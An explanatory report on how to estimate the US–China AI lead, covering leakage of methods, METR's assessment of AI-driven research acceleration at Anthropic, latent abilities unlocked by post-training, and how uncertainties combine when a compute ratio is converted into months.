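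Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them, and the AI Futures Project claims that companies hire rivals' staff partly to learn technical secrets. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. It also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. On balance, the movement of researchers probably favours the United States. Outsiders can see that a researcher has moved, but they can't see what the researcher knew or passed on.

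The most direct evidence of leakage is how long it takes rivals to reproduce a breakthrough. In biology, a small academic team came fairly close to Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Its system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. For reasoning models, several developers followed o1 within months. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic needed only about two weeks after the announcement.

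It is harder to say whether the imitators were more efficient, because the answer depends on the assumed speed of their chips. Epoch AI calculates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. The calculation uses 64 V100 chips running for four weeks at 30% utilisation, which implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations per second for each chip. Epoch AI used 125 trillion for the same chip when it estimated the compute for OpenAI's iGPT-L. At that speed, RoseTTAFold would have taken 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost twice as much as AlphaFold 2.

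Replication times are also subject to selection bias. Researchers can measure them only for breakthroughs that outsiders know about, most of which became known because a company released a product. The data omit methods that a company never revealed, however long its rivals have gone without them. The known cases therefore make methods seem harder to keep secret than they are.

### Whether gaps stay small

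The AI Futures Project argues that companies cannot keep methods secret for long. Rivals can learn a lot by using a model, reading the documents published with it or hiring the people who made it, which is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. A government could impose stricter security, but many researchers would quit if they had to work on a military base without phones, and progress would slow.

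Epoch AI is less convinced that leaks help followers catch up. Leaders also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models. Even a follower that learned a method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to advance. Heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Z.ai also suggests that copying has not replaced research.

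The two positions are compatible, because the size of a gap depends on the speed of progress as well as the speed of leaks. If the leader's efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and its methods take t years to reach a follower that finds nothing on its own, the follower's methods are behind by a factor of gᵗ:

| Leader's efficiency growth per year | Leaks take 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
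|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100-fold | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

Efficiency growth of 100-fold a year is twice as fast as 10-fold a year, because the same gain takes half the time. Doubling the speed of progress therefore widens the gap from 3.2-fold to 10-fold, even if secrets still leak after six months. If better security also doubled that delay to a year, the gap would be 100-fold.

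Both changes become more plausible as AI does more of the research. A leading developer can give its own researchers its best models before anyone else gets them, and can run more copies than a rival with fewer chips. AI systems also don't take secrets to a rival by changing jobs, as human researchers can. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the effect on research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI multiplied research talent by 1,000, but progress sped up only 25-fold because researchers still needed compute to test their ideas. At that speed, a three-month delay would equal more than six years of progress at the old pace. Copying might speed up too, if the follower's own AI systems were good enough.

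### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this has begun comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had unusually deep access for eleven weeks. The work took about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed some 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff did not try the unreleased models themselves and had not asked to.

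METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

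Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Outsiders also lacked some of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress, but he thinks the data from internal models rules out that interpretation.

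METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, the scores imply that efficiency rose much faster than before. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, better methods added about 0.30 units a year and growth in compute added about 0.25. If the total rises 1.9 times as fast while compute grows as before, better methods must add about 0.79 units a year. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 110 every year instead of 6. The same calculation gives 22 with METR's estimate of 1.4, and 8 with its lowest estimate of 1.1. These figures assume that Anthropic had followed the average trend and that the two scales behave alike, and 110 is hard to believe. Still, the range from 8 to 110 shows that a modest disagreement about benchmark scores can lead to a huge one about hidden efficiency.

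METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, though it thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46, compared with a factor of 2 if the company also doubles the compute it uses for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy that extra compute. An outsider trying to estimate the speedup can partly observe R&D compute through chip counts and spending, but has almost no way to measure how much AI systems help a rival's researchers.

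Anthropic has given one of the few public clues to how much coding agents help its researchers. It says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, the agents must have made each Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive. Some colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling productivity would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.46.

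Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which is the quantity an outsider needs. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

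METR's access revealed how a company's public statement can differ from its private one. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. The public statement was not false, but it omitted how close the estimate was to 2.

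News coverage left out more of the finding's detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that the company is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before, without the restriction to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is more careful and says it is unclear how well the result applies to complex real-world work.

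METR compared Anthropic only with its own past, so the result doesn't measure its lead over a rival. OpenAI or a Chinese developer might have accelerated just as much. For an analyst of the US–China gap, the finding mainly means that efficiency trends from before October 2025 may understate how fast at least one American developer has improved since.

### When silence is evidence of absence

An analyst who sees no sign of a secret breakthrough has to decide what that means. It depends on how likely a sign would have been if the breakthrough existed. If p is the initial probability of a secret gain and d is the chance that outsiders would have noticed it by now, the probability after they notice nothing is

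p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose an analyst starts by giving a rival a 20% chance of having a secret tenfold efficiency gain. If the analyst had an 80% chance of noticing such a gain, seeing no sign of one lowers the estimate to about 5%. If the chance of noticing was only 20%, the estimate falls only to about 17%.

If outsiders see no sign of an efficiency gain, that is evidence against it when a commercial developer would have made the gain more than a year ago. The company would have had time and strong reasons to use it in a product, and outsiders would probably have seen capability jump or the price fall, even if they could not explain why. Seeing no sign of a gain is also evidence against one in the architecture of a model with open weights, because anyone can inspect that architecture.

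An analyst can learn very little about recent gains from a rival's releases, since a company may use a new method internally for months before it releases anything. A state project with no customers could stay silent for much longer, as could a company that reserved its best models for its own research. In September 2026, in Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI found it plausible that teams inside the leading companies were seeing large compute multipliers before these showed up in finished models. He doubted that the companies' recent alarm about self-improving AI was evidence of such multipliers.

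A redaction, unlike silence, shows that information exists. Anthropic removed its figures for algorithmic progress, which suggests that it thinks rivals could learn something from them, though a cautious company might withhold ordinary figures too. An analyst should include hidden efficiency in the calculation, because omitting it assumes that both sides' secret methods yield exactly the same gain. For two commercial developers that both release models regularly, a reasonable allowance is an error factor of about 3 either way, which corresponds to methods staying secret for six months while efficiency grows tenfold a year. The analyst should also include a smaller chance of an error factor of 10 or more, and raise that chance if either side stops releasing its best models.

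## Allowing for abilities that later post-training can bring out

OpenAI's o1 was probably made by training GPT-4o a little further, and it did far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and science. GPT-4o therefore had a large latent ability, meaning one that a model does not yet show but could after modest further training or better use. Current models probably have latent abilities too, and an estimate of a lead based on today's test scores leaves them out.

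### Why a test score is a lower bound

A benchmark score describes a model as its developer last trained it, with a particular prompt, set of tools and limit on thinking time. A better prompt or training method found later could raise that score. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues therefore advise treating any measurement of a model's dangerous capabilities as a lower bound. The main exception is a score that the developer has inflated by training for the test.

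The score does not show how much post-training could still raise it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a latent ability may behave exactly like a model that lacks it.

SII and Xinxu AI (2026) describe this problem from the developer's side in *No Second Run*. While pre-training a language model with 30 billion parameters, they wanted to know how good it would be after post-training. Its pre-training scores were a poor guide. For instance, a developer can raise them by mixing fine-tuning examples into pre-training early, which may leave less to gain later. The team therefore lightly fine-tuned copies of the model and tested those. In some periods, the copies' scores were still improving when the model's own scores had stopped rising.

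The finished model needed only 6 billion tokens of fine-tuning, about 0.05% as many as in pre-training, to get the highest average score on four tests of agent tasks, beating models that had been through their developers' full post-training. However, its pre-training data already included more than 100 billion tokens of agents at work, so the fine-tuning had more ability than usual to bring out.

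### Drawing out, teaching and thinking longer

Developers can get more from a trained model in three ways:

- **Elicitation** draws out what the model can already do, through prompts or light training. It is quick and cheap, but the original model limits how far it can go.
- **Teaching** adds a skill that the model lacked. It usually takes more data and compute.
- **Longer thinking** spends more computation on each answer, through a longer chain of reasoning or several attempts. It may need no training, but the developer pays for it with every answer.

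Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, which may make it reason well more often, teach it new ways to reason and lead it to write at greater length, all at once.

To distinguish elicitation from teaching, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the share solved in one attempt but not the share solved in several hundred, the model has probably become more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern, and also that the range of solvable problems often shrank as training continued. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did add new reasoning. Similarly, in a test in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model (the model before post-training) solved 20 of 30 problems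 within 64 attempts, and the version with reinforcement learning solved 19. The team cancelled a longer run because of this result, though 30 problems are very few and the team had not tried the recipes for which others claim better results.

Several experiments from 2026 found new abilities. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), the share of problems that a trillion-parameter model solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while the share it solved at the first attempt kept climbing. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning widened the range of solvable problems when it came straight after pre-training, but not when the model had first studied worked solutions to the same questions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered the average share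 solved within 256 attempts, but that a version with a planned curriculum let the model solve problems the base model could not. The debate continues, and *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) has extended it to agent tasks.

Part of the disagreement may come from how many attempts researchers allow a model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new skills by making the steps within them more reliable. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about a third of the time. A researcher who allowed the original model 100 attempts would probably call this a new ability, while one who allowed 10,000 would probably call it elicitation. For an estimate of the lead,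 the label matters less than the higher success rate, because an ability that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use.

Another approach measures how much a model has to learn from its training examples. Donoway and colleagues define the excess description length as

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. If the ability is latent, the error falls to L after a few examples and the sum stays small. If the model has to learn the skill, the error stays high for longer and the sum grows. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, sometimes only a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports something similar: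 adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one.

These methods require access to the model's training. Outsiders can use them on the open models that most Chinese developers publish, but not on the closed models of the leading American developers.

### The survey of 2023

Davidson and colleagues made the first broad attempt to express post-training gains in units of training compute. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement, and it works like Amodei's compute multiplier.

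"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses data from published papers rather than new experiments, so it can often give only a minimum for how much a post-training improvement is worth in training compute. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the fine-tuning was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

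| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
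| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |

According to Epoch AI's summary of the survey, a typical enhancement improves a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The one-time compute needed for an enhancement was usually less than 1% of the original training compute.

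Some of the estimated gains are probably too high. Researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their method does best. The large models used for comparison were sometimes undertrained for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When extra compute barely improves a score, any other improvement looks enormous when expressed as compute. For cleaned data combined with a vote among many answers, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues found such estimates implausible. Gains also can't be measured in training compute for agents that run code or browse the web, because no amount of it would let a bare language model do those tasks.

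### What the first reasoning models gained

The best-known estimate for a single method comes from *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, it would need about 9 times the pre-training compute used for GPT-4o. The reasoning training itself had probably added less than 20% to the total training compute.

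They repeated the calculation with two sets of competition mathematics problems and with other versions of o1 and its successor, o3. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

The pairing of models is partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Anthropic may have changed more than the reasoning training between its two models. OpenAI's methods also improved along with its compute from one GPT model to the next, so some of the gains that the curve attributes to compute came from better methods, which would make the estimate for reasoning too low. The sample includes no Chinese developer because Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's models offered too few data points for a curve. DeepSeek-V3 is also a poor baseline for R1 because it had already learned from an earlier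 version of R1. An analyst who applies the tenfold figure to both sides of the US–China comparison therefore assumes that the method works equally well for each.

Users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, which helps separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. Ho and Berg compared the model in both modes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. For a tenfold gain, that means a factor of about 3 from each.

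But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so the half that Ho and Berg credit to training includes some of the effect of longer thinking. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), corrects for this by comparing the models at equal length. He plots the newer model's score against the number of tokens in its answers and draws a line through the points. The older model falls only slightly below the line. Reinforcement learning brought a noticeable gain at a fixed length, but most of the improvement came from answers about 30 times as long.

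Ord's comparison is fairer, but the training still matters, because without it the model could not have made good use of so many tokens. The number of tokens matters for a lead estimate mainly because an answer that takes 30 times as many costs about 30 times as much to produce. A developer with few chips could match its rival's benchmark scores but be unable to offer that level of ability to many users, or to run many copies of the model in its own research. Two developers can therefore look equal in effective compute even though one can use its best model far more.

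The balance between computation spent on training and computation spent on each answer varies. *Thomson* (2026) describes further post-training of an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The original model averaged 65.1 on four groups of tests, or 71.2 when it combined four attempts at each answer. The post-trained version scored 71.9 with a single attempt, at about a quarter of the cost per answer. In this case, one-time training raised the score slightly more than quadrupling the computation for every answer did.

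### Newer measurements

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 versions of open models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. This score is a rough measure of how far post-training can take a model with that much pre-training compute, using the methods available at the time.

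This ceiling barely changed from one group of models to the next on four of six benchmarks. The clear exception was competition mathematics, where it kept rising. Before post-training, base models were close to the ceiling on a broad test of knowledge but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. Latent ability therefore seems to be concentrated in reasoning and instruction-following, at least among open models.

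Models with 13 billion parameters show the same contrast. Their ceiling rose from 3% to 94% in competition mathematics but only from 15% to 52% on the knowledge test. These figures overstate the effect of post-training because they hold the number of parameters constant but not the training compute, and the later models also had newer pre-training.

A follower with good post-training could therefore catch up in mathematics while still being well behind in knowledge. An analyst who measured the gap mainly with mathematics problems would conclude that it had almost closed.

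### How one method changes a lead

New chips and new pre-training runs change a lead slowly, but post-training can change it quickly. *No Second Run* describes a three-month pre-training run that the team could afford only once. A trial of a post-training method can take as little as ten hours on one H100, so a team can run dozens. Once a method works, its developer can upgrade an existing model within weeks, and Anthropic reportedly needed only about two weeks to follow o1. The developer can also upgrade all of its trained models at the same time.

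Improvements from post-training may not show up in chip counts or known pre-training runs. Amodei said that most of the improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the version before it came from post-training, according to Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Anthropic was still working on a larger base model at the time.

The effect on a lead depends on who has the method. If g₁ and g₂ are the gains for the leader and the follower, the lead becomes

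(E₁ × g₁) / (E₂ × g₂)

Suppose the leader has six times the follower's effective compute and someone discovers a method worth a factor of ten:

| Who has the method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 6 × 10 | The leader is ahead by 60 times |
| The follower alone | 6 ÷ 10 | The follower is ahead by 1.7 times |
| Both | 6 × 10 ÷ 10 | The leader is ahead by 6 times, as before |

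If the leader finds the method and the follower copies it a few months later, the lead goes from 6x to 60x and back to 6x, even if neither side adds any chips. If the follower finds it first, the follower moves ahead until the leader copies it. An estimate made before the other side catches up could be correct at the time but off by a factor of ten when someone acts on it.

The gain is also uncertain, with Ho and Berg's full range running from 1 to 100 times. If only the leader has the method, it could be anywhere from 6 to 600 times ahead. If only the follower has it, the follower could be anywhere from 6 times behind to 17 times ahead.

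When both sides have the method, the lead stays sixfold only if the method helps both equally. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning helped larger models more, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Zhang and colleagues found that the rise in mathematics performance among newly released models came mainly from those with the most pre-training compute. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is for reasoning training. Suppose, for illustration, that the sixfold lead is entirely in training compute, and that the gain from the method grows with training compute as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. A method that multiplies the follower's effective compute by 10 would then multiply the leader's by about 20, and the lead would double to twelvefold.

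Distillation mainly helps the follower, so it narrows the lead. Benchmarks have a maximum score, and once both sides are near it, their scores no longer reflect the leader's larger gain.

A follower also needs a good base model to upgrade, as DeepSeek had in V3. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives some experimental support for this. With a small total budget, spending nearly everything on pre-training worked best, because extra reinforcement learning did not make up for a weaker base model. As budgets grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% in a model with 20 million parameters. Current models are thousands of times larger, so the percentages will not carry over, but the priority of pre-training over reinforcement learning at small budgets may.

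### Why the swings may be smaller or slower

Post-training that gives a tenfold gain in mathematics can give much less on other tasks. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined. Scores barely improved on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken and on one of creative writing. The share of all tasks that gain little is probably higher, because most benchmarks use questions with easily checked answers, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. In a more extreme case from the 2023 survey, training GPT-3 on human instructions and preferences produced a gain of over 3,900 times when judges rated how well the model followed instructions, but no gain on many standard language tests.

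Leading models are still stronger in some subjects than in others. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 on its capabilities index, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. It is not known how much of this unevenness comes from post-training. Still, which developer leads depends on the subject, so a new post-training method could turn a sixfold lead into a sixtyfold one in mathematics and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

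Post-training gains also overlap, like the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. In *Thomson*, combining four attempts added 6.1 points to the original model but only 2.0 to the post-trained one. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when developers apply several enhancements to the same task, though they had too little data to test this.

The most serious objection is that post-training may no longer take little compute. In Ord's illustration, OpenAI's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raised total compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. But xAI indicated in July 2025 that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Another tenfold increase from there would multiply total compute by 5.5.

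Ord also argues that reinforcement learning uses the extra compute inefficiently. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much thinking raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times as much thinking.

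Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the figure of 10,000 rests on slopes read from a few points on a chart. OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently when it cost so little, and methods have improved since. In a later study at a much smaller scale, a newer algorithm improved more than twice as fast with extra compute as an older one. Longer thinking is getting cheaper too. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

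The reply casts doubt on Ord's exact ratio but not on the arithmetic behind the objection. Developers could multiply reinforcement learning with little added compute only because they had started from so little, and they cannot repeat that with the same method. If further gains take as much compute as pre-training, they will take months instead of weeks and will favour the developer with more chips. A sudden jump by the follower would then require a new idea that needs little compute, as reasoning training was in 2024.

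No one knows how often such ideas appear, since reasoning training is the only clear recent case. Suppose a method worth a factor of ten in effective compute appears every two years and one side has it alone for four months. At any moment there is then a one-in-six chance that the true lead is ten times larger or smaller than an estimate that assumes equal methods. An analyst who has already allowed for hidden efficiency would count some of this uncertainty twice by adding all of it, because a method that only one side has is often secret.

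## Combining the parts and converting the ratio into months

To turn a lead in effective compute into months, an analyst asks how long the leader took to grow by that multiple. Growth compounds, so the calculation uses logarithms:

months of lead = 12 × log₁₀(E₁/E₂) / g

E₁/E₂ is the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, and g is the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, g is 1 and a tenfold lead equals 12 months. A hundredfold lead equals 24 months, because the leader's effective compute took two years to grow a hundredfold.

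The growth rate has two parts. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, g is log₁₀(5) + log₁₀(10), or about 1.7.

### Why independent errors add as squares

The ratio E₁/E₂ is the product of separate ratios for training compute, efficiency and post-training. Taking base-10 logarithms turns the product into a sum and makes the errors symmetrical. With an error factor of 2, half the estimate and double the estimate are both 0.30 away from it on the log scale.

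Adding up the errors themselves would exaggerate the total. Suppose each of three ratios has a 10% chance of being above the top of its 80% interval. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are above it is one in a thousand. Usually some errors are positive and others negative, and they partly cancel. For independent errors, the squares of the typical sizes add up:

total error = √(a² + b² + c²)

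Here a, b and c are the logarithms of the three error factors. The rule is exact for 80% intervals only if each error follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. Secret breakthroughs are rare and large, so they do not fit that shape well.

### An illustrative lead

The illustrative inputs below are plausible for a leading American and a leading Chinese developer in 2026, but they are not an estimate of any real gap. The compute ratio is Parrack's, and its error factor reflects the uncertainty in chip counts. The efficiency error reflects how much a rival could be hiding. The post-training figures are the closest to pure guesses.

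| Part | Central ratio | Logarithm | 80% error factor | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 | 0.54 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Efficiency | 1.5 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Post-training | 1.3 | 0.11 | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| Combined | 6.8 | 0.83 | 4.6 | 0.66 |

The central ratios multiply to 6.8. The combined error is √(0.30² + 0.48² + 0.34²), or 0.66, which is a factor of 4.6. The 80% interval for the lead therefore runs from about 1.5-fold to 31-fold.

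For the growth of training compute, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, gives fivefold a year among frontier language models since 2020. For efficiency, the example uses Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold. The lead is then

12 × 0.83 / 1.70 ≈ 5.9 months

with an 80% interval from 1.2 to 10.6 months. An older growth figure for compute, 4.5-fold a year, would give 6.1 months, so the update changes the result by about five days.

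At this growth rate, each order of magnitude corresponds to about seven months. Compute accounts for 3.8 months of the estimated 5.9-month lead, efficiency for 1.2 and post-training for 0.8. The same assumptions imply a 5% chance that the supposed follower is ahead, and about the same chance that the lead is longer than a year.

The interval would be wider if the analyst compared two particular training runs instead of two stocks of chips. With an error factor of 10 for compute, which is reasonable for an undisclosed run, the interval would range from the follower being two months ahead to the leader being 14 months ahead.

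### Which inputs matter most

So far the calculation has treated the growth rate as known. Ho's 80% interval for efficiency growth runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. At 2-fold, the same 6.8-fold lead is worth 10.0 months, and at 50-fold it is worth 4.2. Changing one input at a time shows how much each one contributes:

| Input | Range | Lead in months | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 0.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 to 9.3 | 7 months |
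| Growth of efficiency | 2 to 50 times a year | 4.2 to 10.0 | 6 months |
| Post-training ratio | 0.6 to 2.9 | 3.5 to 8.3 | 5 months |
| Compute ratio | 1.75 to 7 | 3.8 to 8.0 | 4 months |
| Growth of compute | 4 to 6 times a year | 5.6 to 6.2 | under 1 month |

The last range is Epoch AI's 90% interval, and the others are 80% intervals.

Most of the central lead comes from compute, but most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency. Better chip counts would therefore narrow this estimate less than most people probably expect. Even if the analyst knew the compute ratio exactly, the interval for the lead would shrink only to 1.7 to 10.0 months.

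Including the uncertainty in efficiency growth widens the full interval to about 1.2 to 13 months. The lower end hardly moves, because a very small lead in effective compute converts to very little time at any growth rate.

### Whether compute will keep growing fivefold

The narrow range for compute growth describes past growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The dashboard also shows that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If both companies get the same improvement, Anthropic's compute is growing roughly 6-fold a year and OpenAI's roughly 4.5-fold, which is consistent with the trend.

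But the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The top developers have outpaced it by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which Epoch AI notes they cannot do indefinitely. They have also lengthened their training runs 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects these to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

If compute growth fell from 5-fold to 2.5-fold and efficiency kept growing tenfold, the illustrative lead would lengthen from 5.9 to 7.2 months. It would lengthen more if efficiency depends on compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute. On that assumption, the same slowdown in compute growth would lengthen the lead to 10.3 months.

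The model assumes that compute, rather than research labour, limits progress. That assumption looks less reliable now that AI systems do part of the research. The true effect of a slowdown probably lies between the two figures.

### When errors are related

The squares rule fails if a mistake in one input tends to go with a mistake in another. For two inputs the corrected formula is

total error = √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

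where ρ is the correlation between the errors, from −1 to 1. Positive correlation widens the interval and negative correlation narrows it.

| Assumption about the errors | Combined error factor | Lead in months (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and efficiency partly offset each other (ρ = −0.5) | 3.5 | 2.1 to 9.7 |
| All independent | 4.6 | 1.2 to 10.6 |
| All partly move together (ρ = 0.5) | 8.3 | −0.6 to 12.4 |
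| All move together completely (ρ = 1) | 13 | −2.0 to 13.8 |

A negative figure means that the follower is ahead.

If an analyst infers efficiency as a residual, any error in the compute estimate produces an opposite error in efficiency, and the two cancel when multiplied. An analyst who does this for the same models that the lead describes can justify a narrower interval than the squares rule gives.

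Several things reduce or reverse the cancellation between errors in compute and efficiency. If efficiency gains grow with compute, as the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest, an analyst who underestimates the leader's compute will probably underestimate its efficiency too. Secrecy has a similar effect, since a company that hides its training methods usually hides its post-training methods as well. A forecast that takes compute from chip counts and efficiency from a general trend also loses the cancellation. For such forecasts, the third row of the table is more appropriate than the second, and it gives the follower about a 12% chance of being ahead instead of 5%.

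### How leaks limit the efficiency ratio

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* agrees with the AI Futures Project that American and Chinese developers quickly learn each other's methods. If they learn them within six months, and efficiency grows tenfold a year, the efficiency ratio is at most about 3.2.

The illustrative efficiency ratio could be as high as 4.5, so a firm belief in six-month leaks would rule out part of its range. Cutting the error factor from 3 to 2 lowers the maximum ratio to 3.0 and narrows the lead to between 2.0 and 9.8 months. This is one of the few ways to shrink the interval without new data from inside a company, but the assumption about leaks is hard to check.

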